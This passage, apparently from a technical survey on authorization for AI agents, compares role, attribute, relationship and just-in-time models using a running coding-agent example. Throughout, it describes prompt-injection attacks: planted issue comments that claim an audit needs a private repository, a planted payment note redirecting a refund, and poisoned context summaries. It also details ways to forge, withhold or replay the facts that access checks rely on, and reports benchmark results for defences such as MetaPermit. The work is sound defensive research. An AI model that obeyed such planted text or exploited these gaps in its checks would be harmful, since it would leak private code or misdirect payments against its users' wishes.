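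Information is harder to recover. If the coding agent reads C at minute 5, revoking read C at minute 6 prevents further reads but leaves the code in the agent's context. The operator's software can clear that context and any stored copies, or apply the high-watermark rule to stop the agent from writing to public repositories. These measures work only while the code stays in systems the operator controls. If the agent has already published it, the operator can delete the public copy but cannot retrieve copies that other people have made.

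## Attacks on the attributes and context behind a decision

A check at the moment of action is reliable only if the facts it uses are correct. Santos-Grueiro's proof assumes that the systems supplying those facts are trustworthy. An attacker who can alter the facts can get an action allowed without breaking the policy or stealing a credential. If the task register shows the stage "release" while the coding agent is still summarising issues, the decision point will follow its rules and allow an unwanted deployment.

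These attacks differ in what the attacker changes. For each attack, the table gives an example for the coding agent's attribute policy and the equivalent in the other three models.

| Change | Attributes | Roles | Relationships | Temporary grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged value | The stage reads "release" too early | An administrator assigns the wrong role | A planted edge links task 417 to C | A false reason for needing C |
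| Withheld value | The release-freeze status is missing | A conflicting role is missing from the record | The "suspended" relationship is missing | The approver doesn't learn that A is public |
| Stale value | The stage still reads "fix" after the fix | A role outlasts the job | An old copy of the graph contains a deleted edge | An approval outlasts its task |
| Value inferred from poisoned text | A model labels reading C as relevant | A model picks too broad a role | A model extracts a false link between A and C | A model finds a false reason convincing |
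| Altered task description | The recorded task now involves C | The role fits the wrong task | The task has an edge to C from the start | A request for C matches the altered task |

### Forged values

*An Insider Threat Mitigation Framework Using Attribute Based Access Control* (Balogun and Takabi, 2023) lists three ways attributes can become wrong: a software error, forgery of an existing attribute, and the creation of a new attribute that somebody then assigns to a user or resource. The last is easy to overlook. For example, a register might stop the agent from changing the stage of task 417 but let it add a field that an old rule still accepts as an exemption.

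In the example session, the simplest forgery is for the agent to set its own stage, which requires no break-in if the register allows it. The policy never grants more than three permissions at once, a maximum reached during "fix-library". But the agent can switch stages at any time, so it can use any stage's permissions at any point in the hour.

| What the agent can change | Permissions within its reach | Permission-minutes |
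|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Those of the current stage | 125 |
| The stage | Read A, write A, read B, deploy | 4 × 60 = 240 |
| The stage and the repository names, under the reusable policy | All six | 6 × 60 = 360 |

In the second case, an instruction planted in an issue could make the agent change A and deploy the result during the first ten minutes, when the developer has asked only for a summary. In the third case, the agent could also read C and write to it, although writing to C is not one of the example's six permissions.

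A forgery lasts for different lengths of time in the other models. Suppose an attacker obtains read access to C at minute 5, when the agent should have only read A:

- If an administrator wrongly assigns and activates the broad Reader role, the agent can read C for the remaining 55 minutes. It can also read B for 40 minutes in which it has no need to, so the excess is 95 permission-minutes.
- A planted edge from the task to C adds 55 permission-minutes, or 15 if the policy requires every edge to expire after 15 minutes.
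- A false reason that wins a 15-minute lease adds 15 permission-minutes, unless somebody renews it.

Any of these is long enough to copy the code.

False reasons are also the easiest of the three for a stranger to supply, because the agent may repeat them without recognizing that they are false. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) describes attacks that leave the task unchanged but use outside text to claim that it requires protected information for compliance, an audit or an eligibility check. If the tool's input has a suitable field, the model may fill it with that information, and the resulting call can be valid and complete the user's task. For the coding agent, an attacker might plant a comment claiming that an audit of the build requires a file from C. A developer who saw only the agent's explanation would read a plausible reason that the attacker wrote.

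### Confidence in attributes

The NIST guide *Attribute Considerations for Access Control Systems* (Hu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 2019) suggests recording how far an organisation can trust each attribute value. The table applies the guide's three-level example scale to the coding agent's stage changes.

| Confidence | Typical basis | Coding agent's equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Self-report or a public third-party source | The agent reports that the fix involves B |
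| Medium | An authenticated source | The test server reports that the tests have passed |
| High | The original source, or an authenticated source with a service agreement | The developer asks for the fix through the host program |

A rule can then test the confidence level along with the value:

permit deploy if stage = release and confidence(stage) ≥ medium

The guide's example is a record of a person's self-reported details, which might be good enough for a request for public information but not for access to a sensitive system.

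Decisions often combine values that deserve different levels of confidence. Rule R3 lets the agent read B if the task is 417 and the stage is "fix-library". The task number deserves high confidence because the host program sets it, but that condition is true for the whole hour. If the agent supplies the stage, access during that hour depends only on a low-confidence value, which an average of the two levels would hide.

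A digital signature shows who sent a value and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the value was true. If the register signs a stage that it received from the agent, the decision point will receive the agent's own claim with a valid signature. Hu and colleagues ask for a chain of evidence showing that an authoritative source verified the value before others passed it on. Even a trustworthy source can be wrong. In their example, someone may accept that a credit score comes from a particular agency and still dispute the score.

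Attributes of resources need the same protection. According to the guide, a requester must not be able to modify them to manipulate a decision. Suppose the high-watermark rule takes each repository's level from a settings file in that repository. After the agent has read C, the rule stops it from writing to A because A is public. But if the agent can write to A before reading C, it could first change A's level in that file to "private". After reading C, it could then copy C's code into A, which anyone can still read. The rule must instead take the level from the service that controls who can see the repository.

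### Withheld values

An attacker who can't change a value may be able to leave it out. Crampton and Morisset (2011), in *PTaCL*, a language for writing attribute policies, named this an attribute-hiding attack and believed they were the first to identify it. Consider a policy in which a denial overrides a permit:

```
permit  every request
deny    if conflict = true
```

The policy refuses a consultant with a conflict of interest, but lets the same consultant in if the request omits the conflict attribute, because the second rule then doesn't apply. OASIS warns about this weakness of negative rules.

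PTaCL distinguishes "no conflict" from "no information about a conflict" by giving every test three possible results: 1 if the value matches, 0 if the attribute is present with some other value, and ⊥ if it is missing. When the result is ⊥, the decision point works out what would happen both if the rule applied and if it didn't. It allows the request only if every possible outcome is "permit".

| Conflict attribute | Test result | Possible outcomes | Decision |
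|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | Deny | Deny |
| False | 0 | Permit | Permit |
| Missing | ⊥ | Deny or permit | Deny |

This makes the attribute required. A policy writer can also mark an attribute optional, which turns ⊥ into 0 and lets the attack succeed again.

The repair works because the test is monotonic. Let q be a full request and q′ a request with some of the same attributes left out. A test t is monotonic if

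t(q′) ∈ {⊥, t(q)} for every q and every q′ ⊆ q.

Leaving something out can make the result unknown but can't change a 1 into a 0 or a 0 into a 1. Crampton and Morisset proved that, if every test in a policy is monotonic,

outcomes(q) ⊆ outcomes(q′).

Removing information from a request may add possible outcomes, but it never eliminates any. If the full request would lead to "deny", then "deny" is still a possible outcome of the shortened request, so the decision point refuses it.

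Attributes with several values are harder to protect. Suppose a company lets its staff read confidential files unless they also work for a competitor. A consultant's full record has two entries, "employer = this company" and "employer = competitor". If the consultant withholds only the second, the employer attribute is still present, so the test for the competitor returns 0 instead of ⊥. Requiring the attribute doesn't help, because any one value satisfies the requirement.

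One remedy is an all-or-nothing source, which supplies either every value of an attribute or none. Hiding the competitor then means hiding both employers, so the test returns ⊥. If nobody can guarantee such a source, the policy writer can use only rules under which additional attributes never turn a permit into a refusal. The standard combining algorithms, including "deny-overrides", don't meet that condition.

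Griesmayer and Morisset (2013), in *Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance*, call a policy resistant if every request it allows would still be allowed with more information added. In their example, an organisation sponsored by Austria and France does not let reviewers assess documents from their own compatriots. Two policies might protect a document submitted by an Austrian:

| Reviewer's nationalities | Deny Austrians, allow others | Allow French citizens, deny others |
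|---|---|---|
| French | Permit | Permit |
| Austrian | Deny | Deny |
| French and Austrian | Deny | Permit |

Under the first policy, a reviewer with both nationalities gains access by hiding the Austrian one. The second policy is resistant, meaning that hiding brings no advantage, but only because it admits that reviewer even when both nationalities are disclosed, which breaks the organisation's rule. A better policy would permit access only if "conflict = false", with the value supplied by an office that had checked all of the reviewer's nationalities. A reviewer who left that value out would lose access.

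Griesmayer and Morisset also built a tool that searches for counter-examples by removing one value at a time. This is enough because any larger omission that gains access must include a single step at which the decision changes. A policy with eight tests on two attributes needs at most 1,024 × 10 = 10,240 comparisons instead of about a million. Of 300 randomly generated policies, 252 were resistant. Real policies may differ, but an organisation can use the tool to check a particular policy before relying on it.

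An agent can't withhold a stage that the decision point fetches from the register, but the host program might lose information by accident. Suppose the program lists every type of source the session has read, and a rule denies writes to public repositories if the list includes "private". If the entry for C disappears when the program shortens the session's history, the list still contains "public" and looks complete. Recording a single level that can only rise is safer, because if that value disappears, the test returns ⊥ and the decision point refuses the write.

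### Stale values

A stale value was once true, so it can carry a valid signature from the right source. Someone who recorded the register's signed message "stage = fix" at minute 20 could send it again at minute 50 to regain write access to A. Hu and colleagues describe a defence against such replays in which the source signs its answer together with information from the system that asked. The decision point could send a new random number with every query and reject any answer that doesn't contain it.

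Replay protection doesn't help if the decision point stores values itself. The NIST guide recommends keeping a recent set of attributes for emergencies when the source is unreachable. This keeps legitimate work going, but it also gives an attacker a reason to cut the source off. If the register becomes unreachable at minute 44, a decision point that uses its stored copy will keep the agent in the stage "fix-library". By minute 60, the agent will have held write A and read B for 15 minutes too long (30 excess permission-minutes) and will have been unable to deploy.

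The operator could limit the age of stored values, with a shorter limit for more powerful permissions. For example, a two-minute-old stage might be recent enough for reading A but not for writing to it. The agent would lose write access soon after an outage began, which would interrupt the fix, but the attacker would gain little from causing an outage.

### Values inferred by a model

Some useful facts aren't recorded in any database, such as whether reading B serves the developer's request. A system can check this only by asking a person or a model. SEAgent avoids the problem by using labels that stay fixed while it runs, but such labels can't describe how a particular call relates to a particular task.

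Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, use a language model to supply the values and fixed rules to make the decision. For each proposed tool call, the model receives the user's request, the tool's description, the call's arguments and the results of earlier calls. It then fills in five attributes:

| Attribute | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Does the user want an action? | True, false |
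| How clear is the user's goal? | Clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible |
| How risky is the action? | High, low |
| Does the tool serve the goal? | Direct, prerequisite, supporting, misaligned |
| Does the request justify the arguments? | Aligned, misaligned |

The decision point goes through nine rules and applies the first that matches:

1. Deny if the user wants no action.
2. Deny if the goal is incomprehensible.
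3. Deny if the tool is misaligned.
4. Deny if the arguments are misaligned.
5. Deny if the goal is ambiguous and the risk is high.
6. Deny if the tool is only supporting and the risk is high.
7. Allow any remaining call with low risk.
8. Allow if the goal is clear and the tool is direct or a prerequisite.
9. Deny everything else, including invalid output from the model.

The attributes have 96 possible combinations (2 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 2), and the rules allow eight of them. A reviewer can therefore examine the entire policy, which is rarely possible with attribute rules.

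In one example, Alice asks an agent to refund $1,500 to Bob. An attacker named Eve has planted a note in the transaction history instructing the agent to send the money to her. The payment tool directly serves Alice's goal, so a rule based only on the tool would allow both payments. The model labels Eve's account as misaligned, and rule 4 blocks the transfer. The agent receives the reason for the refusal and tries again with Bob's account, which rule 8 allows.

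### How well MetaPermit resists attacks

Ma and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, an extension with longer, more open-ended tasks in which instructions from third parties are sometimes useful. The two benchmarks supplied 1,509 pairs of a user task and a malicious goal. The researchers ran each pair with five styles of planted instruction, which gave 7,545 attack cases. The comparison also included the defences CaMeL, which separates planning from the processing of untrusted data, and IPIGuard, which fixes a graph of permitted tool calls before the agent reads outside text.

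| Defence | MiniMax-M2.7: attacks succeeded | MiniMax-M2.7: tasks completed | Qwen3-235B: attacks succeeded | Qwen3-235B: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.85% | 62.8% | 26.49% | 62.4% |
| CaMeL | 0.27% | 25.8% | 0.46% | 42.2% |
| IPIGuard | 0.91% | 30.3% | 3.14% | 42.0% |
| MetaPermit | 0.08% | 53.9% | 0.00% | 50.1% |

The 0.08% represents six cases. In all six, the benchmark's scorer found the attacker's text in the model's private reasoning, where the model was rejecting it, so the agent executed no malicious calls. The result with Qwen3-235B is the stronger evidence because, without protection, that model carried out about 2,000 of the attacks, while MiniMax-M2.7 resisted nearly all of them.

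MetaPermit was less protective with a small model. When Qwen3-8B served as both agent and labeller, 1.50% of attacks succeeded (about 113 cases), compared with 9.01% without MetaPermit. MetaPermit also blocked or disrupted much legitimate work on the tasks most like the coding agent's. On AgentDyn's GitHub tasks, completion under attack fell from 54% to 30% with MiniMax-M2.7 and from 69% to 19% with Qwen3-235B. CaMeL completed none of these tasks with either model.

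Ma and colleagues also report that MetaPermit's decisions were 31% more consistent than those of a model that answers "permit" or "deny" directly. They ran 50 authorization queries 20 times each. MetaPermit gave the same verdict every time for 21 queries (42%) and the direct model for 16 (32%), so the improvement amounts to five queries. MetaPermit's verdict changed at least once for the other 29. The five labels were even less stable, with only three queries producing the same set in every run. The verdicts varied less because the rules often lead from different sets of labels to the same decision.

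In a separate comparison on a sample of the attack cases, MetaPermit completed more tasks than the direct judge (46% against 42% with MiniMax-M2.7, and 29% against 13% with Qwen3-235B) and let through slightly fewer attacks. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the typed labels and describe the output format as the only difference between the systems. But the prompts in their appendix also differ in that only MetaPermit's warns the model that tool results are untrusted and may contain planted instructions. This warning may explain some of the advantage.

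Only two of the five attributes, whether the user wants an action and how clear the goal is, are defined to depend on the trusted request alone. Ma and colleagues conclude that retrieved text cannot influence these two. But in the version they tested, the model produces all five labels from a single prompt that includes the tool results, so the separation relies on the model following its instructions. A separate call that received only the user's request would enforce the separation.

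Even then, the two protected attributes could not stop Eve, because they have the same values for any payment made under the same request, whether it goes to Bob or to Eve. The attribute that distinguishes the two payments comes from comparing the arguments with the request, and the model often needs the tool results to judge whether an argument is legitimate.

Ma and colleagues tested the labels under attack by giving the model 95 malicious calls with planted text that disclosed the attributes and approval conditions and told the model which labels to choose. The text changed the risk label to "low" in 16 calls. It also affected the two supposedly protected attributes, one in two calls and the other in one. It never changed either alignment label, and the rules blocked all 95 calls.

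This attacker knew the defence, but Ma and colleagues used one fixed text and did not revise it after each failure or search for more effective wording. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) points out that adaptive attacks have repeatedly defeated detectors that try to separate instructions from data, so a single fixed text is a weak test. Even for attacks like this one, no successes in 95 attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of about 3%.

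For the coding agent, the decision would depend almost entirely on the last attribute. At minute 30, the name of repository B appears only in the build log. Under MetaPermit's prompt, the model should label such a value as misaligned unless the original request makes it necessary. If the model decides that fixing A requires B, rule 8 can allow the read. If not, rule 4 blocks it, whatever the other labels are. If a planted comment presented C as the source of the fault, the same model would have to decide whether fixing A requires C.

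### An altered task description

Several systems derive a policy from the user's request, which they treat as trustworthy, instead of judging each call. In a long session, when the context becomes too long, the host program can replace older parts, possibly including the request, with a summary written by a model. This step is known as compaction. The summary may combine the user's words with text from documents the agent has read.

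*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* examines systems that derive their policy from such a summary. With two different policy generators, the resulting policy allowed payments to the attacker's account in 91% and 59% of cases, even though the user had named the intended recipient. Policies derived from the user's own words never allowed these payments. The models that wrote the summaries flagged planted instructions but not an account number presented as ordinary data, so filtering out commands would not have removed that number.

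If an attacker plants a statement in the context used to set permissions, every later check can work correctly and still enforce the attacker's version of the task. Suppose the host program compacts the coding agent's context at minute 10, and the summary includes a planted statement that the build's configuration is in C. A policy derived from that summary might let the agent read C until minute 60, adding 50 permission-minutes. A classifier that predicts permissions from the task description, such as Noyan's, would also grant too much if given the same summary. In a role system, the summary could lead the operator's software to activate a role that includes C.

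The operator can prevent this by storing the developer's messages unchanged, outside the agent's reach, and deriving every policy from them. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* tests a gate that protects the decision while the agent continues to work from the summary. No attacker action succeeded in 40 attacked sessions. The gate also withstood eight attacks designed specifically against it, including one that replayed old records through files the agent could write. However, the original messages don't mention B, so this protection doesn't settle how the agent can legitimately get access to B.

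### Evidence and authority

A system cannot repair a build if it ignores all text from outsiders, because the build log is such text. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that text an attacker could have written, including issues, build logs and messages from other agents, may serve as evidence but may not directly determine protected parts of an action, such as the choice of tool or whether an approval exists. A validator can convert evidence into a checked value for one use. For example, it could accept "B" from the log as the name of a repository to investigate, but not as proof that somebody had approved access to B.

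Zhou and Zhang distinguish evidence that settles a choice the grant left open from evidence that would widen the grant. The directory entry that identifies Alice is the first kind. An instruction in the document to copy in Bob is the second, and the document has no authority to widen the grant, even if Bob does work on the project.

Restricting the form of an answer does not give its source that authority. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow that asks a source whether a draft has approval for external release and accepts only "yes" or "no". An attacker can insert very little text this way, but a single "yes" could release confidential data, so the system has to check that the source is entitled to give the approval. MetaPermit's labels raise the same problem, because the single word "aligned" can determine whether money leaves an account.

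Some systems let a model expand the agent's permissions during the task. *ToolFence* (2026) turns the user's request into an initial set of permissions and uses a second model to add more when a legitimate next step falls outside that set. This avoids interrupting the user, but if the second model reads tool results, an attacker's text can influence its decision. Progent instead requires a person to approve any wider policy.

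A user can also authorize some adaptation in advance. Zhou and Zhang suggest that a user could let an agent follow instructions in a manager's task list within a fixed set of actions. Similarly, the developer could let the coding agent read whichever one library the build log identifies, provided it was on A's dependency list before the session. If B is on that list and the log identifies it, the agent could read B under the existing grant. A forged log could send the agent to the wrong library on the list, so the developer should leave out any library whose code is too sensitive to risk. If C isn't on the list, no log entry or comment can add it, and the agent would have to ask someone with authority to widen the grant.

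## Combining the models and checking what the combination allows

An organisation can use all four models together, because each can narrow what the others allow. Surapani and colleagues conclude that authorization for agents has to be hybrid, with roles for broad entitlements, attributes for the circumstances of a call, and relationships for links such as ownership. With temporary grants as a further layer, the rule for the coding agent is:

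allowed = role limit ∧ user's rights ∧ attribute conditions ∧ live grant

The symbol ∧ means "and", so one failed test is enough to refuse a call. A call must pass all four tests when its action takes effect, as in commit-time authorization.

### Two calls at minute 35

Suppose the operator gives the coding agent the three broad roles and activates them when needed. The developer's rights come from the relationship graph, the four stage rules supply the attribute conditions, and every permission beyond read A needs a 15-minute lease. At minute 35, the agent asks to read a file in B. It then follows the planted instruction and asks to read one in C.

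| Layer | Read B | Read C |
|---|---|---|
| Role limit | Pass: Reader covers B | Pass: Reader also covers C |
| Developer's rights | Pass: the developer is in the platform group | Pass: the developer owns C |
| Attribute conditions | Pass: the stage is "fix-library" | Refuse: no rule permits reading C |
| Live grant | Pass: the lease runs until minute 45 | Refuse: nobody has issued one |

The outcome of the request for B depends on the attribute conditions and the lease, because the other two layers would have passed the same request at minute 5, when the agent had no use for B. The outcome for C depends on the attribute conditions. The missing lease also blocks the call, but the agent could request one, and the issuer would check the attribute rules before granting it.

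Removing a layer has different effects:

- Without the attribute conditions, access to C depends on whoever approves leases, and a false reason might persuade that person.
- Without leases, the attribute conditions still refuse C. But if the operator's software failed to record the end of the fix, the agent could go on reading B indefinitely.
- Without the check on the developer's rights, both answers stay the same at minute 35. If the developer had left the platform group at minute 33, however, no other layer would refuse B.
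- Without the role limit, both answers also stay the same. A narrower limit would do more. If the operator removed C from Reader, neither a forged register entry nor a mistaken approval could open C.

The roles alone allow 265 permission-minutes. The developer may read B but not write to it, so the second layer removes write B and leaves 230. The attribute rules remove 60 minutes of read C and 45 minutes of unneeded access to B, which leaves the required 125. The leases remove nothing more when the other layers work. If the software missed the end of the fix and left both the stage and the Developer role unchanged, the leases would limit the excess to ten minutes of write A, provided nobody renewed them.

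Each layer can also refuse legitimate work. If each wrongly refused 5% of legitimate requests, independently of the others, the four together would refuse 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%. Adding a role limit to Noyan's classifier slightly increased such refusals. Four layers that each let through 10% of attacks would together let through only 0.01% if their errors were independent, but that is unlikely. For example, an attacker who entered C in the task register as the task's library could satisfy a reusable attribute rule and also give the issuer a reason to grant the lease.

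### Restrictions lost in translation

Every component can apply its own rules correctly and still let the agent do something nobody approved. In Zhou and Zhang's mail example, the policy correctly limits the agent to sending one summary to Alice, but the credential lets it send any mail. To prevent the agent from mailing Bob, either the mail service has to receive the policy's limits or another component has to enforce them before the request reaches the service.

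Zhou and Zhang state the general condition as

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

Here P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it. E(M(P)) is the set of effects those controls allow, and α translates those effects into the policy's terms. ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. The controls allow delivery to Bob, which the policy does not permit, so the condition fails. Blocking some permitted messages would not violate the condition, but it would prevent useful work.

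The coding agent's lease on B could fail the same way. A one-hour GitHub token issued at minute 30 would still work at minute 70, so the operator would have to revoke it at minute 45 or keep it behind an enforcement point that checks the lease.

A program can check the condition automatically if the policy and the descriptions of the tools' effects use a sufficiently restricted logic, the translation α never leaves out a resource that a call could reach, and the agent has no route around the controls. Zhou and Zhang suggest writing an "effect contract" for each tool, listing the resources it may access, the data it may send, who may receive them and what it may change. A contract that omits an effect would let unauthorized actions through, and one that lists impossible effects would block permitted work. Somebody also has to update the contract when the tool's behavior changes, even if its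 name and arguments stay the same.

Restrictions can disappear earlier, when somebody turns written requirements into a policy. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a musician's app with the rule that band members may download tracks. If the policy tests only whether a user's role is "band member", members of any band can download the album's tracks. The policy has to test whether the user belongs to this album's band. If the policy's vocabulary cannot express that difference, no later check can detect the mistake.

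AutoCedar has a person or a language model review small pieces of the requirements before another model writes the policy. It uses the approved pieces to calculate "floors", the requests the policy must allow, and "ceilings", the limits on what it may allow. A solver then checks the finished policy against both. In 200 cases with a reference policy, AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the reference in 89.0%, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote the policy directly. The ceilings cover only actions that the requirements mention, so a rule that allowed some other action would pass every check.

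A policy can also be valid and far too strict. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used language models to turn an 88-rule policy for medical-record agents into code. They replayed recorded runs of 300 ordinary tasks under three setups. The rules blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which an agent tried to write to a record. They measured how much of the written policy the code enforced, not whether agents could still do their work, so the high block rates don't show that the policy was good.

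### Listing what an agent could do

Before an agent starts work, a reviewer may want to know everything it could do. With roles, the reviewer can look this up and see that the coding agent's three broad roles give it all six permissions. *Fine-Grained Tool Authorization for AI Agents* contrasts this lookup with attribute rules, where answering the same question requires testing every rule against every combination of attribute values.

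In a relationship graph, the reviewer searches outwards from the task or backwards from a resource. At minute 35, a search from task 417 shows that the agent can read and write A and read B. The search covers only the edges that exist at that moment, and ten minutes later the agent's access is different.

A list of active temporary grants shows what access the agent has now, but not what it could obtain. That depends on the issuer's rules, which a reviewer can examine, and on the decisions of the people who approve requests, which nobody can list in advance.

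### Analysing attribute rules with Cedar

A solver can answer the question for attribute rules without testing each combination separately. The best-documented case is Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Cedar supports roles and attributes directly and can express relationships. It allows a request if at least one "permit" rule matches and no "forbid" rule does. The reusable version of the coding agent's rule for libraries might look like this:

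```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"coder",
  action == Action::"read",
  resource
) when {
  context.task.stage == "fix-library" &&
  resource == context.task.library
};
```

To find out whether the agent could ever read C, a program translates the policy into a logical formula and adds the condition that the action is "read" and the resource is C. The solver then searches for values that make the formula true. No such values exist for the four original rules, which name A and B, and this proves the agent cannot read C at any stage. For the reusable rule, the solver can produce a counterexample: a task in the stage "fix-library" whose library is C.

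Cedar permits this kind of analysis because its designers restricted what policies can express. Groups in Cedar can contain other groups, but no group may contain itself, even indirectly. A formula that states this rule for every possible group can leave the solver without an answer. In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) state the rule only for the finite set of groups and other entities that a policy can refer to, which is enough. They contrast Cedar with Rego, a more expressive policy language based on the logic language Datalog. An analyser for Rego would be hard to build because no algorithm can decide in every case whether two Datalog programs are equivalent.

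Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, used the proof checker Lean to verify five analyses from an AWS service. They check whether a policy denies every request, whether it allows every request, whether one policy allows everything another does, whether two policies are equivalent, and whether two policies allow no request in common. The last analysis can show whether an agent can read C, by comparing the agent's policy with one that permits only reading C. If the solver is correct, these analyses neither miss a violation nor report a false one. On eight example applications, a typical query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve, and the tool found possible mistakes in three of the applications. Each application had only 2 to 15 policies, so these times may not hold for a large company's rules. A version of the service now runs in production.

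AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* shows a mistake that such a tool can catch. A photo-sharing policy lets users view their own photos and any others that aren't private. A developer splits it into three simpler rules, one of which forbids access to private photos. The analysis shows that the new rules, which look equivalent to the original policy, are less permissive because owners can no longer see their own private photos.

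The solver checks what the rules would do with any valid attribute values. It doesn't check whether those values are true or track events over time. Mondl and colleagues point out that Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests, so another component has to supply the task's history. For the high-watermark rule, the solver could prove that the agent cannot write to public A while its level is 1, but not that the level becomes 1 after the agent reads C.

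Algorithms can analyze some rules about sequences of actions. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) identifies a class of such rules that includes requiring sign-in before access, setting limits per recipient and banning sending after revocation. Counts in this class can only rise, but if a policy language has two counters that can also fall and that rules can test for zero, no algorithm can determine for every policy whether it forbids anything.

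### The undecidability result of 1976

All these methods check what a given set of rules allows. It is harder to determine whether an agent could gain new permissions by using the ones it has, for example by creating other agents and delegating to them. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied this problem with an access matrix in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). The matrix has a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each object, and each cell lists the subject's rights to that object.

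Commands change the matrix. Each command tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, carries out a fixed list of operations, such as adding a right or creating a subject. For example, a file's owner can run a command that gives somebody else the right to read the file. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands could put a particular right into a cell that didn't contain it before.

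Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system. Their proof uses a matrix to simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each subject represents one cell of the machine's tape, and the subject's rights to itself record the symbol in that cell. Commands simulate the machine's steps and create a new subject when the machine needs more tape. One chosen right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can predict that for every machine.

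The result doesn't prevent anyone from answering the question for a particular system or a restricted class. Harrison and colleagues compared it to grammars. No algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, yet most programming languages have grammars of a kind that people can test. Restrictions on the commands change the answer:

| System | Can an algorithm decide safety? |
|---|---|
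| Any system in the model | No |
| No command creates subjects or objects | Yes, but probably in exponential time |
| Each command performs one operation | Yes, though Harrison and colleagues considered such systems unrealistic |
| A specific system by Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976) | Yes, in time proportional to the system's size |

The last row comes from *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security*. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found an error in the original proof of how hard the problem is for systems whose commands each perform one operation, and they set out to correct it.

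The coding agent's basic role system is far simpler than the general case because the agent cannot change UA or PA, so its roles set a fixed limit. Delegation can also be simple to check. If each step in a chain can only narrow authority, no sub-agent can exceed what the first person may do, however long the chain is. A reviewer then has to check only that person's permissions, or any smaller set further along the chain.

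This reasoning fails if an agent can obtain authority from outside the chain. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, imagine an agent that may spend $20 on one computer with read-only access. The payment, order and delivery are all correct, but the computer arrives with an administrator's credential. They propose quarantining each new resource until the system has determined what the resource can do and checked this against the task's limits. They restrict their method to registered types of resource whose effects the system can work out, and cite the 1976 result as the reason for not attempting the general case.

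Predicting what an agent *will* do is a separate problem. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether an agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. With limits on memory and running time, the question becomes decidable but remains too hard to answer in practice. Permission analysis avoids this problem by assuming that the agent might use any permission it has, so it counts read C as a risk even if the agent would never use it.

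### Where three deployments enforce their rules

Surapani and colleagues assess three configurations, none of which is an audited production system. Two follow published specifications or product documentation. The third is an illustration, because they found no documented example of an agent workflow between organisations.

| Configuration | Enforcement point | What it checks | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
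| Model Context Protocol tool server with OAuth 2.1, a draft standard for access tokens | The tool server | The token and its scopes, on each request | Rules about arguments or earlier steps |
| Amazon Bedrock Agents, a managed service | AWS's identity and access system | Whether the agent's service role may take this action on this resource | The task and the person behind it |
| Two organisations whose agents work together | Each organisation separately | Its own rules | A shared decision, and a way to verify that delegated authority became narrower |

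None of the configurations narrows authority when one agent calls another. In Bedrock, for example, an agent calls another with its own service role's permissions, not a reduced version of those the user delegated. The configurations also don't limit what an agent can infer from several sources together. Surapani and colleagues recommend combining the first configuration's scopes with Bedrock's platform identity and logging, and adding an independent enforcement point that checks arguments and earlier steps.

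The location of that point affects what it can decide. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains a request to send the user's salary information to an outside address. A guard next to the model can inspect the proposed email but may have no record that the address came from the invitation. A sub-agent that calls the mail tool directly also bypasses this guard. A wrapper around the mail tool can check the recipient but cannot distinguish this message from one the user wanted. The mail service's gateway receives a valid token and an outside address, so it has to allow all such messages or none.

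A guard can refuse the message for the right reason only if it runs in the software that coordinates the agents and has a record of where each piece of text came from. If a call bypasses that software, only a check at the mail service can stop it. For the coding agent, the host program has access to the task and its stage, while GitHub receives only the token. If the agent bypasses the host program, only the token's limits still restrict it, so the token should permit no more than the current grant.

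### The four models side by side

The table compares the models when an organisation uses each one alone.

| Model | Unit of decision | Response to a task change | Administrative work | Ease of audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-based | An operation on a resource, tested against the active roles | Somebody activates another role, or an administrator creates or changes one | Designing roles in advance, with more roles for a closer fit | Easy: look up the agent's roles and their permissions |
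| Attribute-based | A single request and the facts about it | The next request gets a new answer once an attribute changes | Writing rules and keeping attribute values accurate | Hard by hand, but a solver can analyse a restricted language such as Cedar |
| Relationship-based | A path through the graph from requester to resource | Software adds or removes an edge | Keeping the edges current and removing old ones | Moderate: a search shows who has access under the current edges |
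| Just-in-time | A request for a permission for a limited time | The agent requests the permission and later returns it or lets it expire | Handling approvals and renewals, and choosing lease lengths | Easy for live grants, but future grants depend on the approver |
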